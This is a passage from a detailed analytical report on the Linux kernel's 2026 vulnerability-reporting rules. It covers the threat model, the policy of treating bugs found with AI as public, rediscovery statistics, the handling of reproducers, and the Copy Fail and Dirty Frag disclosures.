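| Hardening failures | Ways around an extra layer of defence that lead to no demonstrable harm | Defeating address randomisation, which makes it hard to predict where code sits in memory |
| Random information leaks | Small pieces of data that the attacker cannot choose | A few leftover bytes in a reply from the kernel |
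| Non-conforming devices and media | Hardware or disks that break the specification their driver follows | A crafted file-system image, meaning disk contents that someone has altered to confuse the kernel |
| Physical access | Attacks that require touching the machine or using special equipment | Reading memory through an expansion port |
| Regressions | Features that have stopped working or become slower, and problems that proper permissions and limits would prevent | An update that makes copying files slower |

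There are exceptions. A driver bug counts if it defeats the driver's documented protection against hostile input. Physical attacks count if the administrator has set up a technology meant to stop them, such as an IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach.

Kernel developers still want to hear about bugs in these classes. When Kroah-Hartman seemed to want only patches for some of them, Tarreau replied that "we want them in any case", but not sent to the security list.

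Tarreau's first draft, from 26 April, excluded a bug if the reporter had to "first undermine the system they are attacking". This principle explains the exclusions for configuration and privileges, but not the one for small leaks, where the attacker may have undermined nothing and the developers have judged the harm to be slight.

Kroah-Hartman asked for a more readable list. He wanted the threat model in its own file because different parts of the kernel trust different things. Tarreau worried that reporters wouldn't open a second file. Kroah-Hartman answered that AI tools are good at following links, and Tarreau asked him not to forget "the minority of humble humans still sending honest reports".

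Between May and early September, developers replaced "security bug" with "vulnerability" throughout the list of exclusions, according to a copy of the Linux kernel documentation. This makes it easier to distinguish a vulnerability, which breaks one of the kernel's promises, from an urgent bug that needs the private list. The developers also created the class for non-conforming devices and media. In May, crafted file-system images had their own entry, with the softer wording that they were "generally not security bugs". Fake USB devices were listed under laboratory conditions, which was odd because they also work outside a laboratory.

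### Five hypothetical bugs

Suppose that each of these bugs affects a current kernel, and that a person found it without AI, so the rule about AI-found bugs doesn't apply.

- Any user can read every other user's private files with a few ordinary commands. This breaks the promise of isolation, takes no skill, and affects almost every shared Linux machine. It belongs on the private list.
- A program crashes the machine, but only the administrator can run it. This falls under excess initial privileges, so the finder should report the bug publicly.
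- An error message shows an ordinary user the address of something in the kernel's memory. The threat model excludes such leaks, although the finder must still report them and developers must still fix them. The report can be public.
- An ordinary user can crash any machine that has a certain network card, which its maker stopped selling 15 years ago. The bug breaks the kernel's promise about availability, so it is a vulnerability, but few people are in danger. It doesn't meet the test for the list.
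- An ordinary user can freeze the machine by running a program that uses up all the memory. This is the borderline case.

The memory bug seems to break the promise that ordinary users must not be able to make the machine unresponsive. When Askar Safin asked on the mailing list in June whether it is a security bug if an ordinary program can crash the system, Kroah-Hartman answered "Yes." But Safin pointed out that distributions often set no limits on memory or on the number of programs a user can start. Kroah-Hartman called this "a distro problem, not a kernel problem".

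Whether to report the problem privately depends on how the program uses up the memory. If it keeps requesting more and the administrator set no limit, the kernel is working as configured. If the administrator set a limit and a kernel bug lets the program exceed it, the kernel has failed to enforce a protection, and the finder should report the bug privately. A finder may not be able to tell which case applies.

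### What to do when unsure

Tarreau advises reporting such cases privately. The security team would rather sort out a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. He adds that sending an ordinary bug to the list doesn't speed up the fix and takes time away from other reports.

This advice is reasonable because the team can move an ordinary bug to a public list but can't make a serious hole private again once someone has posted it publicly. However, first-time reporters are the most likely to be unsure, and their reports take the most work, so the advice lets through some of the mail the test was meant to keep out. The threat model will reduce that mail only if it leaves fewer reporters unsure.

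Some reporters may choose the private list because they expect faster or better treatment there. In a discussion on 2 May, quoted in an exchange with Demi Marie Obenour, Tarreau explained why private reports tend to get slower or worse treatment. Developers have to ask for data that the finder hesitates to share, and sometimes have to convince a finder who plans to present the bug at a conference that it needs fixing now. Patches written in private also "rarely resist publication", because the maintainer finds problems with them once they are public.

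### Objections to the threat model

The exclusion of malicious USB devices drew the most detailed objection. Kroah-Hartman had said that Android cared about them "but no one else", and that groups who want protection should send patches. Obenour replied that Google's Chrome OS did too, and probably Qubes OS, which isolates programs from each other. Another program, USBGuard, exists specifically to stop unauthorised USB devices from taking over a machine. She added that tools like Cellebrite's, which extract data from locked phones, commonly break into the kernel over USB.

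Obenour proposed sending USB reports to the security teams of Chrome OS and Android, which would have a reason to fix the bugs quickly. Tarreau answered that the threat model only recorded the existing situation, in which the kernel trusts the hardware it runs on. He suggested that such teams become co-maintainers of the code they care about. Obenour thought this made sense, but asked for a documented way to do it.

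The threat model still had no such procedure in early November. The revised text also excludes devices that report values outside their documented ranges, so the exclusion has become more explicit since she objected. Obenour's point about phones is strong, because attacks already in use are hard to dismiss as unimportant. But it doesn't show that these reports belong on the private list. The few developers who read the list could do little with them if the USB maintainers didn't consider the bugs urgent.

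Crafted file-system images raise a similar problem. In the kernel's threat model, only an administrator can mount a disk, meaning attach its contents to the system, and the administrator is responsible for what is on it. But many desktop systems mount a memory stick as soon as someone plugs it in, and the user may not realise that they are trusting its contents. Under the threat model, distributions must deal with such gaps through their own settings. Tarreau hoped the model would help them find where they promise users more security than the kernel provides.

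Safin objected to the wording. Users are supposed to get a "fair share" of the machine, so unfairness in the scheduler (the code that divides up processor time) could count as a security bug. And because protection against processor flaws is only "best-effort", someone could conclude that the next serious flaw of this kind should be reported openly. Kroah-Hartman told Safin to be reasonable, since "this isn't a legal document", and noted that hardware flaws have their own reporting process. That is a fair answer for human readers, but it is less convincing for AI tools, because under the new rules reporters are supposed to give them the file, and they may take a loose phrase literally.

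Safin found one clear mistake in the text. Its example of a file open to ordinary users was one that only the administrator can read. By early November, the text used a different file as its example.

Before the developers accepted the threat model, Shuah Khan reviewed it and asked for clearer examples. Khan found the rule about user namespaces hard to understand and wanted the text to name the debugging features it excluded. Khan noted that the settings for one scheduling feature switched on such a debugging feature. Tarreau agreed that his sentence was confusing, removed a double negative and added examples, such as sending signals to programs or changing the network configuration. He also put the names of the debugging features in capitals so they would stand out.

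Khan's request for a section on bugs found with experimental tools is less settled. Tarreau asked whether Khan meant experimental parts of the kernel, and the next version of his text excluded those parts but had no section on experimental bug-finding tools.

Kroah-Hartman expected that parts of the kernel would need their own threat models, and at least one soon did. Salaün (2026), in *landlock*, proposed one in July for Landlock, a feature that lets programs restrict their own access to the system. Reporters kept describing Landlock's intended behaviour as a way around the restrictions, because its rules were scattered across old e-mails and commit messages. The general threat model had been public for almost two months by then but had not stopped these reports.

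### Why an excluded bug can still get a CVE

The kernel's CVE team applies almost the opposite standard, and describes itself in the Linux kernel documentation as "overly cautious". Like the threat model, the team excludes bugs that affect only unsupported kernel versions, so these get no CVE. Otherwise it leaves users to work out which bugs matter to them.

In July the team published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. Schaumann (2026) wrote in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that nobody could feasibly prioritise individual kernel changes at this rate. Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at CIQ, which sells a Linux distribution, then had several Claude models assess all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July. Alsawaf concluded that none warranted an emergency update on Linux systems in general, but singled out nine (about 2%) as serious on particular systems.

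By this assessment, hardly any of the 481 bugs would have met the security list's condition about many users. However, the models ruled out some bugs partly because a fix already existed, which is true of almost every kernel CVE. They may therefore have missed bugs that deserved private handling before the fix came out.

Some of the 481 bugs appear only with debugging options that production systems don't use, or only after an administrator mounts a disk. Under the threat model, such bugs are not vulnerabilities, yet each has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. This contradiction has been harder to overlook since the developers changed the wording from "security bug" to "vulnerability".

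David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but was speaking for himself, defended the CVE team's caution. He added that caution is more sensible now that AI is becoming very good at turning "minor bugs" into vulnerabilities. This argument also counts against the narrow test for the private list, because excluding weaknesses and hardening failures becomes riskier if AI makes minor bugs easier to exploit or combine. Alsawaf looked for such combinations among the July bugs and found one plausible pair, but no proof that it would work.

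Both standards save kernel developers time. The narrow test keeps ordinary bugs away from the few people on the security list, and broad CVE assignment spares the CVE team from working out how dangerous each bug is on each kind of machine. Distributions and users have to do that work instead, or install every update. Kroah-Hartman replied to Schaumann that all companies need to rethink how they update their software, and that the kernel is not special. Peter Gutmann, another participant, objected that many devices run old kernels with special hardware support and never get updates. Wheeler answered that a system nobody can update is insecure whatever the CVE team does.

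## Why should a bug found with AI be treated as public?

The kernel developers treat a bug found with AI as public because they expect other people, including attackers, to find the same bug within days. This is probably right for a bug that a common tool finds on a simple request. It is much less certain for a bug that took unusual skill or effort, but the rule has no exception for those. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

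1. Widely available AI tools lead different people to the same bugs.
2. If one person has found a bug this way, others will soon find it too, and some of them will be attackers.
3. Keeping the bug secret then protects few people.
4. Secrecy slows down the fix.
5. Therefore, developers should handle the bug in public.

Most of this argument came up on the kernel's mailing list between 6 and 8 May 2026, in the discussion that produced the rule, though nobody there wrote it out like this.

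### The debate of 6 to 8 May

Maintainers of other projects had begun to doubt embargoes a week earlier. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who helps lead vulnerability handling at the cloud software project OpenStack, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) to the public oss-security list. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability a researcher had found with a language model, and to abandon embargoes for such bugs. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that separate groups were reporting the same issue to his team before the embargo had ended. Kroah-Hartman added that the kernel developers were getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

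On 6 May, Torvalds responded to Tarreau's draft definition of a security bug by proposing to go further, with a rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". He reasoned that a private list is only useful for secret bugs, and that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is not secret. He excluded bugs that took special hardware or a government's resources to find. He had spent the previous week clearing e-mail that had piled up during the merge window, and he admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced him.

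Tarreau replied that the rule would help the security list a lot, but that the reason for it was "only 99.9% true". In his own experience of finding bugs with these tools, the results depend a lot on how a person works with the tool, and even more on luck. Occasionally the user helps the model rather than the other way round, and then perhaps nobody else has found the bug. He suggested letting reporters use the private list if they were fairly confident that nobody had repeated their work. But he didn't know how to phrase the exception, and most reporters already thought their own work was exceptional.

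On 8 May Kroah-Hartman wrote that he would "violently agree" with Torvalds. He also argued that AI companies see what their models produce and feed it back into later models, which makes the bug public anyway.

Peisach objected that a bug anyone could find is different from a bug many people know about. Anyone has always been able to look for bugs in open-source code, but an announcement alerts many people to a bug that few, if any, had noticed. Peisach compared such a bug to a needle in a haystack and asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs.

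Tarreau answered that when a language model finds a bug, this proves that the bug can be found that way, so someone else will probably find it too. Besides the duplicates, he described a test in which he asked a model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug across all of the kernel's networking code. Without any further hint, it found a bug that someone had recently published. As for a temporary rule, he said that the team regularly updates the document as circumstances change.

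The version he posted the next day contained the rule without his exception. It was also broader than Torvalds's proposal, which was about standard tools. The text in the Linux kernel documentation applies to anyone who "resorted to AI assistance" to identify a bug, including a company using its own unreleased model and a researcher who spent a month guiding an ordinary one.

### Do common tools lead people to the same bugs?

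Different AI models often find the same bug, but less reliably when the bug is difficult or the code is in C, like most of the kernel. The largest test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), comes from AISLE, a company that develops AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Ten cheaper models searched vulnerable versions of eight open-source projects for 95 bugs that AISLE's system had already discovered, with four attempts per bug. An automated judge counted a find only if the model had identified the same faulty code, cause, attack condition and impact.

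The best model found 65 of the 95 bugs. When the models were first given a short briefing on the code, 21 of the bugs were found by all ten models and 11 by none. The models did worse on the 45 bugs in C programs such as curl and OpenSSL. The median model found 14 of these (31%) and the best found 28, and all ten models missed nine.

These figures may be too high for the kernel, which was not among the eight projects. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, and the bugs were already public, so some models' training data may have included them. However, none of the ten models was among the strongest of its time.

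*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports how three models did on six harder bugs, all linked to Anthropic's model Mythos. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models would probably do better. The paper concludes that the public evidence can't separate the strength of Mythos from its users' search setup and spending. Either the model or the way it was used could put a bug out of most people's reach.

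Anthropic has used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. If only a model's maker and a few partners can use it, Torvalds's point about standard tools doesn't apply to bugs that only that model can find.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently AI models report the same flaws when run repeatedly. The researchers work for Snyk, which makes a conventional scanner that gives the same result every time. They ran Claude models in five configurations, five times each, on ten small JavaScript programs. Of the models' 158 findings that Snyk's scanner had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of their 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of these other reports were false alarms, but one flaw that the scanner had missed was probably real, and the models reported it in all 25 runs on that program.

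Two people with the same tool will therefore tend to find the same obvious bugs and differ on the rest. The kernel is far harder to search than small JavaScript programs, so the overlap is probably smaller there.

### How likely is a second finder?

A simple model shows how much depends on the difficulty of the bug. Its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 100 people search the kernel independently, and that each has the same chance, p, of finding a certain bug. One of them finds it. Each of the others misses it with a chance of 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of the other 99 finds it is:

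1 − (1 − p)^99

This comes to about 86% if p is 2%, and about 9% if p is 0.1%. Someone who worked unusually hard or was unusually lucky may well have found a bug of the harder-to-find kind. Treating it as public would reveal a bug that would otherwise have stayed secret about nine times out of ten.

The risk also depends on the period the 2% covers. If it is each person's chance over a whole year, spread evenly, the chance that any of the other 99 finds the bug in a given week is less than 4%, and a week's embargo would be fairly safe. The case for the rule therefore depends on evidence that others find the same bug within days, as Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau described.

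However, people who use the same AI tool do not search independently, because a bug that is easy for the tool is easy for all of them, and they all miss any bug it can't recognise. Suppose that each user has a 20% chance of finding one bug in ten, and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the other nine. The average chance is still about 2%, but the chance that at least one of 99 people finds a randomly chosen bug is now only about 18%, because most bugs are hard to find.

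But a bug that someone has just found with the tool is almost certainly one of the easy ones, so the chance that at least one of the other 99 finds it rises to about 96%. This is the best argument for the rule, and it is what Tarreau meant when he told Peisach that a find proves the bug can be found. The argument fails if the finder did something the others didn't, such as building a special test system or guiding the model through weeks of analysis, because such a find is weak evidence of what the tool would do on a simple request.

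In AISLE's benchmark, Simecek and colleagues found that repeated attempts by one model on the same bug agreed more than independent attempts would, which supports the point about shared tools. Different models' blind spots overlapped only partly, so results from people with different tools are closer to independent. Many people also give their tools nearly the same instructions. Kroah-Hartman's slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* show a one-line command much like Carlini's script.

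### Rediscovery before AI

Even before AI tools, different people often found the same bug. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerability records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. In 12.7% of them, at least two parties had reported the bug. Such records miss some cases. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

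*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, reported much lower figures. Ablon and Bogart had access to a private group's stock of more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities without a public fix, and calculated how much of such a stock outsiders find and disclose in a given period. They suggested that the overlap was small because people who collect secret exploits look for different bugs, and use different methods, from people who report bugs.

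The security writer Hanno Böck objected that nobody can calculate the true collision rate from this data without knowing what all the other secret groups have found. He is right, and RAND's figures are a minimum because they leave out bugs that two groups found and neither disclosed.

Tarreau's count of about one duplicate a day allows a rough comparison with the kernel. If the team was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, those reports described 4 to 9 different bugs, so the one with a second finder made up 11 to 25% of them.

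| Bugs | Source | Period | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, high and critical severity | Herr and colleagues | One month | 6.9% |
| Android, high and critical severity | Herr and colleagues | One month | 13.9% |
| Private stock of exploits | Ablon and Bogart | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Private stock of exploits | Ablon and Bogart | One year | 5.76% |
| Kernel security list, early May 2026 | Estimate from Tarreau's count | A few days | 11–25% |

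The kernel's share is not far above the older figures for Android, but its duplicates arrived within days. The bugs also differ in severity. Most of those sent to the kernel's security list are ordinary, so the list's duplicates may exaggerate how often two people find the same dangerous bug. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding bugs, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe bugs and 28.1% of those one level down. But duplicates also undercount rediscoveries, because people who find a bug after its fix is public have little reason to report it.

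Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, gave a higher estimate, saying that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*). Even at that rate, most reports were not duplicates, so the rule's claim that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers" is too strong for the numbers the developers have given. The rule's only cited evidence is the security team's own experience, which outsiders can't check.

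ROI AI (2026), a company that reports bugs, disputed the whole idea in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. It was replying to Bachmeyer, who had pointed to the duplicates Lang's team was seeing. ROI AI had sent a dozen reports to OpenStack and wrote that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or duplicate. If 15% of reports are duplicates, 12 reports would include no duplicates about 14% of the time, so this experience is compatible with Tarreau's count. At Robinson's 30%, it would happen only about 1% of the time. But OpenStack is a different project, and it may not have told ROI AI about every duplicate.

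### Does secrecy still protect people?

The security list can't show how many attackers have found a bug, because attackers don't report what they find. Tarreau thought that criminals were "probably already playing with" bugs of this kind and might have been for weeks or months. He was guessing, but searching is cheap. Kroah-Hartman's slides describe an unnamed person who spent $10,000 on AI over three days, searched 200 targets and confirmed 108 critical flaws, which works out to less than $100 each.

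The slides also give an average time to exploit, which falls from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2026. A negative number would mean that attacks typically begin before a fix or an announcement. Kroah-Hartman names no source for these figures. An average like this can only include bugs that somebody exploited, so we can't use it to estimate how many secret bugs attackers know.

A second finder also needn't be an attacker. In the example of 100 independent searchers with a 2% chance each, if ten of the other 99 are attackers, the chance that at least one attacker finds the bug is about 18%, far below the 86% chance that any of the 99 does. If the reporter publishes the bug, every attacker who reads the list knows about it. Peisach's objection is strongest here, because an announcement can bring in many more attackers even when one already has the bug.

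Tarreau replied that reporters would keep their reproducers off the public lists. He thought this would slow down "script kiddies", who run attack code written by others and whom he considered the most damaging group. Withholding reproducers would do less to stop a skilled attacker who can work from a description.

Peisach had used Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws, as an example of the harm publicity does. The finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed to an embargo until 12 May, but a third party broke it on 7 May. The iTnews headline *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* described this as two people finding the same bug. By the third party's own account, though, they had read a public fix, recognised the security hole behind it and written an exploit, without knowing of the embargo. The case is therefore poor evidence for rediscovery by AI, but it does show that an embargo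 protects little once the fix is in a public repository.

Torvalds gave a similar example in Minneapolis, according to Vaughan-Nichols. He said the developers had fixed a bug the week before, and within three hours somebody had published a blog post about its implications. In earlier years, he said, usually nobody would have worked out what a quiet fix was for. Such quick analysis weakens the case for secrecy after a fix is public, whether or not the finder used AI. Before then, secrecy can still protect users if no attacker knows about the bug.

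### Do AI companies make the bugs public?

If Kroah-Hartman is right about AI companies, a bug stops being secret as soon as a hosted model finds it, which would make the argument for treating it as public much simpler. In an e-mail that Tarreau quoted on 8 May, Kroah-Hartman wrote that "all of the modern LLMs" feed their output back into the model, and that outside companies monitor the output at the very least. He gave no evidence for either statement. Stanley had also described this use of prompts and results as known practice, without giving a source, but asked how long the delay would be.

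Training on users' conversations can't explain why two people report the same bug within two days, because a company has to train and release a new model before that model can repeat something from an earlier conversation. Even then, another user would have to ask a question that brings the bug up. Whether a company trains on a customer's conversations at all depends on the service and the contract.

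Monitoring is more plausible, but a conversation isn't public just because a company can read it. Giving a bug to a hosted model takes it out of the reporter's control. That is a good reason not to share confidential information with one, but it doesn't mean attackers can read it.

The case for the rule rests on many people doing the same search, and it would be just as strong if no AI company kept any data. Kroah-Hartman advises developers to run models on their own machines, which he says in *Linux in the Land of LLMs* "keeps everything private". If the danger came from AI companies, the rule should exempt bugs found this way. It doesn't, and Tarreau's test shows why it might not need to, since his local model found a published bug without any AI company seeing the search.

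### Does secrecy slow the fix?

Torvalds thinks keeping bugs private "only makes them harder to deal with". Tarreau agreed, and had already complained about the quality of patches written in private. Under Tarreau's plan of 8 May, maintainers would get help with private bugs from the security team and with public bugs from the mailing lists. He worried that a long report written by a language model could intimidate maintainers who had never received a security report before.

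Stanley described the same difficulty at OpenStack. Its processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports it was trying to manage in private, even with a 90-day limit on embargoes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) listed the maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that run the internet's address system, among those who seemed to agree that such embargoes had become pointless.

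ROI AI argued the opposite in its message of 20 May, writing that private reports let developers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under time pressure and help attackers. A maintainer who learns of a serious bug from a public list does have to fix it while attackers can read the same message. But a maintainer who has no time for a private report won't necessarily fix the bug sooner.

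None of these people compared how long public and private fixes actually take. They mostly describe a problem of volume. Secrecy adds little work when there are few reports, but with several a day, the extra work delays everything else, including work on the few dangerous bugs that should stay private. This is a reason to take ordinary bugs off the private list, however they were found. It doesn't by itself justify publishing a dangerous bug that nobody else has found.

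Publicity can also put reporters off. ROI AI was disappointed that OpenStack had made one of its reports public, and wrote that it would not have reported the bug if it had known this would happen. A bug that goes unreported doesn't get fixed. It is not known how many finders would withhold a report for this reason, and a company that wants credit for its discoveries may mind publicity more than most finders do.

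### Bugs that took unusual effort

Tarreau's exception would have covered the cases where the argument for the rule is weakest, but it would have required reporters to judge their own work. A reporter knows how long a search took, but not how many other people did the same search. If most reporters believe their work is exceptional, most would use the exception, and the security team would again have to sort the reports itself.

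A test might be a better guide than the reporter's opinion to whether a bug is still secret. The reporter could have a widely used model search the same part of the kernel several times, in new sessions and without hints, to see whether it finds the bug. This is roughly what Tarreau did with the networking code. If the model finds the bug repeatedly, other people will probably find it soon. If it never does, the reporter has some reason to think the bug is still secret, although a different model might find it. The rule doesn't ask for such a test, and somebody would still have to check the result.

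Without an exception, the rule is simple to apply, but it depends on reporters being honest. A reporter who wants to report a bug privately can leave out that they used an AI tool, and the developers have no reliable way to tell.

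## What may a reporter publish, and what should stay private?

A person who finds a kernel bug with AI may publish a fix and a plain description of the fault. Code that triggers or exploits the bug should go only to the maintainers. The kernel developers have followed this division since May 2026, although in November they moved most of the written report into the private category. Publishing the fix still carries a risk, because an attacker can study the patch to find the bug it fixes.

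### How a bug can be public while its exploit is not

In Minneapolis, Torvalds told people to consider AI-found bugs public, but also not to publish serious bugs before the developers could fix them. The two instructions are compatible because by "public" he meant that other people have probably found the same bug, and fewer people will have a working attack, since that takes more effort.

On 8 May, Kroah-Hartman wrote to the mailing list that "having a full reproducer in public is not good", but that general comments about a bug should go to public lists more often. About an hour later, Tarreau sent him a paragraph for the rules. Under it, reporters would treat AI-found bugs as public but hold back their reproducers. Kroah-Hartman approved it.

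A report can contain a description of the fault, a fix, a reproducer and an exploit. The description and the fix improve when many people read them, but only the few developers who test the fix need the reproducer. The Linux kernel documentation calls working exploits "extremely helpful" but does not require them, and the security team won't release an exploit without the reporter's consent unless the exploit is already public.

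Developers can still get the reproducer by private e-mail, so leaving it out of the public report hardly inconveniences them. This is a better reason for the rule than the limited protection it gives. AI tools can often both find a bug and write a reproducer for it, so an attacker who has found the same bug may not need the reporter's code.

The rules also apply only to what people send to the kernel project. The developers can't stop a company from putting an exploit on its own website.

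### The May and November versions

The table shows where each kind of material goes. The last column covers bugs that were found without AI and meet the test for the private list.

| Material | Found with AI, May text | Found with AI, November text | Private bug found without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Public list, in the full report | Public list, with the fix; the full report goes privately to the maintainers | Private |
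| Fix | Public list | Public list | Private for up to 7 days after it is ready, or 14 in exceptional cases |
| Reproducer | Private, if a maintainer asks for it | Private, with the full report | Private, with the full report |
| Exploit | Not mentioned separately, but the reason for withholding reproducers applies | Private, with exploit details left out of the commit message | Private |

Under the May text, every security report had to include a reproducer, but people reporting an AI-found bug had to wait until a maintainer asked before sending theirs. A maintainer who read such a report on a public list had to write to the reporter and wait for an answer before confirming the bug. Under the November text, the reporter sends the reproducer at the start, along with a pointer to the public patch so that the maintainers can match the two.

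The November text gives the public less information than the May text did, although news coverage presented it as a move towards openness. Under the May text, a public report would list the affected versions, the conditions under which the bug occurs, and its impact. Now the impact belongs in the private message, and the public sees the patch and what Goodtech describes as a neutral description.

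A patch must still carry a "Fixes:" tag, which names the commit that introduced the bug. Distributions need this to work out whether their own kernels are affected, and attackers can use it for the same purpose.

In May, Tarreau's sentence on reproducers covered only bugs found with AI. According to Pogorelec, reporters must now also keep reproducers private for bugs outside the threat model if publishing the code could affect users' security. The broader rule is more consistent, since a reproducer is equally dangerous however the reporter found the bug.

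The November text also promises that reporters who follow the procedure for AI-found bugs "will never be blamed for it". The promise is useful because the procedure involves publishing a fix for a dangerous hole before any user can install it, which many security researchers would consider irresponsible.

"Private" is used fairly loosely here, since the reporter sends the sensitive material to every maintainer of the affected code. The documentation describes including a wrong maintainer by accident as "nothing dramatic". Emily Shepherd objected on oss-security that most organisations share security reports only with people who strictly need them, and she wanted all reports to go to the security team alone. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) asked whether anything was leaking and answered that users already trust these maintainers to write the code. He added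 that making "a tiny group of people" do all the work would not scale, and he was right about that, given the number of reports the team was receiving.

### One bug under both versions

Suppose Dana uses an AI tool to find a bug in a common network driver. The bug lets any user of the machine gain administrator privileges. She has a tested patch and a reproducer.

Under the May text:

1. On Monday Dana posts her report to the public list for the driver. It names the file and the affected versions, explains that any user can become administrator, and includes the patch. She mentions that she has a reproducer.
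2. On Tuesday a maintainer asks for the reproducer, and Dana sends it privately.
3. On Wednesday the maintainer confirms the bug and accepts the patch.

Under the November text:

1. On Monday Dana posts only the patch to the public list. Its message explains that the driver fails to check a value and names the commit that introduced the mistake.
2. The same day she writes privately to the maintainers, describing the impact and attaching the reproducer as plain text, with a pointer to the patch.
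3. On Tuesday a maintainer confirms the bug and accepts the patch, which the automatic tests have already checked.

Under both versions, an attacker can read the patch from Monday. Under the May text, the attacker can also read that the bug gives any user full control of the machine, while under the November text they have to work this out. But a distribution's security staff who follow the same public list then have to work it out as well, and they need to decide which of the day's patches is urgent.

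If Dana had found the bug without AI, she would have sent everything privately. The developers could have held back the finished fix for up to a week, and she could have warned the distributions in the meantime.

The November procedure also adds a way to make mistakes, because Dana has to send two messages about one bug to different places. Even experienced organisations can send a single message to the wrong place. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro to buy and report vulnerabilities, appears to have posted several unpatched kernel flaws to the public mailing list instead of the private one. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reported that two of them scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and could let attackers run their own code over a network.

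### Zijlstra's alternative

On 7 May, the day before Tarreau wrote the paragraph about reproducers, the kernel developer Peter Zijlstra proposed a different dividing line. He thought a public report could include a reproducer for a crash but not a "full blown exploit". A reporter who had gone to the effort of making a full exploit, with or without AI, would use the private list, and everyone else would report in public. He admitted that this too might be "a very thin/short rope".

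His test has two advantages. Reporters know whether they have written an exploit, but they can't know how many other people have found the bug. And with a public reproducer, anyone on the list could help confirm the bug and test the fix.

However, the test depends on what the reporter has done, not on how dangerous the bug is. Two people could find the same bug and send it to different places because only one of them wrote an exploit. The test would also be easy to get around, since AI tools have made exploits less work to write. A reporter who wanted private treatment could ask a tool for one, and the project would have rewarded people for producing exploits.

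Under the kernel's threat model, a user without special privileges should not be able to crash the machine. When a bug makes this possible, the crash reproducer is already an attack, yet Zijlstra's approach would allow reporters to publish it. The developers chose the stricter rule, which avoids these problems but leaves outside testers without the reproducer.

### Two flaws in the spring of 2026

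While the developers were discussing these rules, two serious disclosures went badly. Both involved local privilege escalation, which lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator. In both cases, at least part of the fix was public while the exploit was still private. These cases are therefore the closest thing to a test of the procedure the project adopted in November.

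Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the kernel for nine years. Theori credited the discovery to an AI tool it sells for finding vulnerabilities. The company reported the bug to the kernel developers, who fixed it in the mainline. About four weeks later, on about 29 April, Theori published a website and a working exploit. Most major distributions had no update ready, because nobody had told them that this fix was more important than any other.

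It is unclear how much the kernel developers knew. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, asked exactly what the company had told the security team. James assumed that the report had been enough to show that the flaw was easy to exploit. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the CVE team had no idea an exploit was about to appear. Both could be right, because by Kroah-Hartman's account the two teams do not discuss reports with each other.

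Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws, to the kernel developers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to netdev, the public list for networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. On 7 May he gave the details and his exploit to linux-distros. Under his timeline, quoted in the forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, everyone would keep quiet for five days unless someone else published an exploit first. Someone did so that same day after working backwards from a public fix, and Kim then released everything.

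| Flaw | Kernel developers told | Distributions told | Exploit public | Fix at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | More than four weeks before publication | Not in advance | About 29 April | In the mainline for about four weeks, but missing from most distributions |
| Dirty Frag, first flaw | 29–30 April | 7 May | 7 May | Public, but not yet in the distributions |
| Dirty Frag, second flaw | 29–30 April | 7 May | 7 May | Patch posted, but the kernel still unpatched |

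Accounts from the time can give a different impression. The Record, a security news site, quotes Kim as writing that "no patch or CVE exists" because the embargo had been broken. He had already posted patches, so he presumably meant that users had no update to install. The statement about CVEs was soon out of date, since Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, announced a CVE number for the first flaw on the morning of 8 May.

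Torvalds said in Minneapolis that the developers had twice learned of a flaw at the same time as everyone else. If he meant Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, his description fits the exploits better than the bugs. The developers had fixed Copy Fail weeks earlier and had known about Dirty Frag for a week, but the publication surprised them. This agrees with Kroah-Hartman's account of Copy Fail, in which the developers received an ordinary bug report and nobody warned them about the exploit. The people who had no time to prepare patches were mostly at the distributions.

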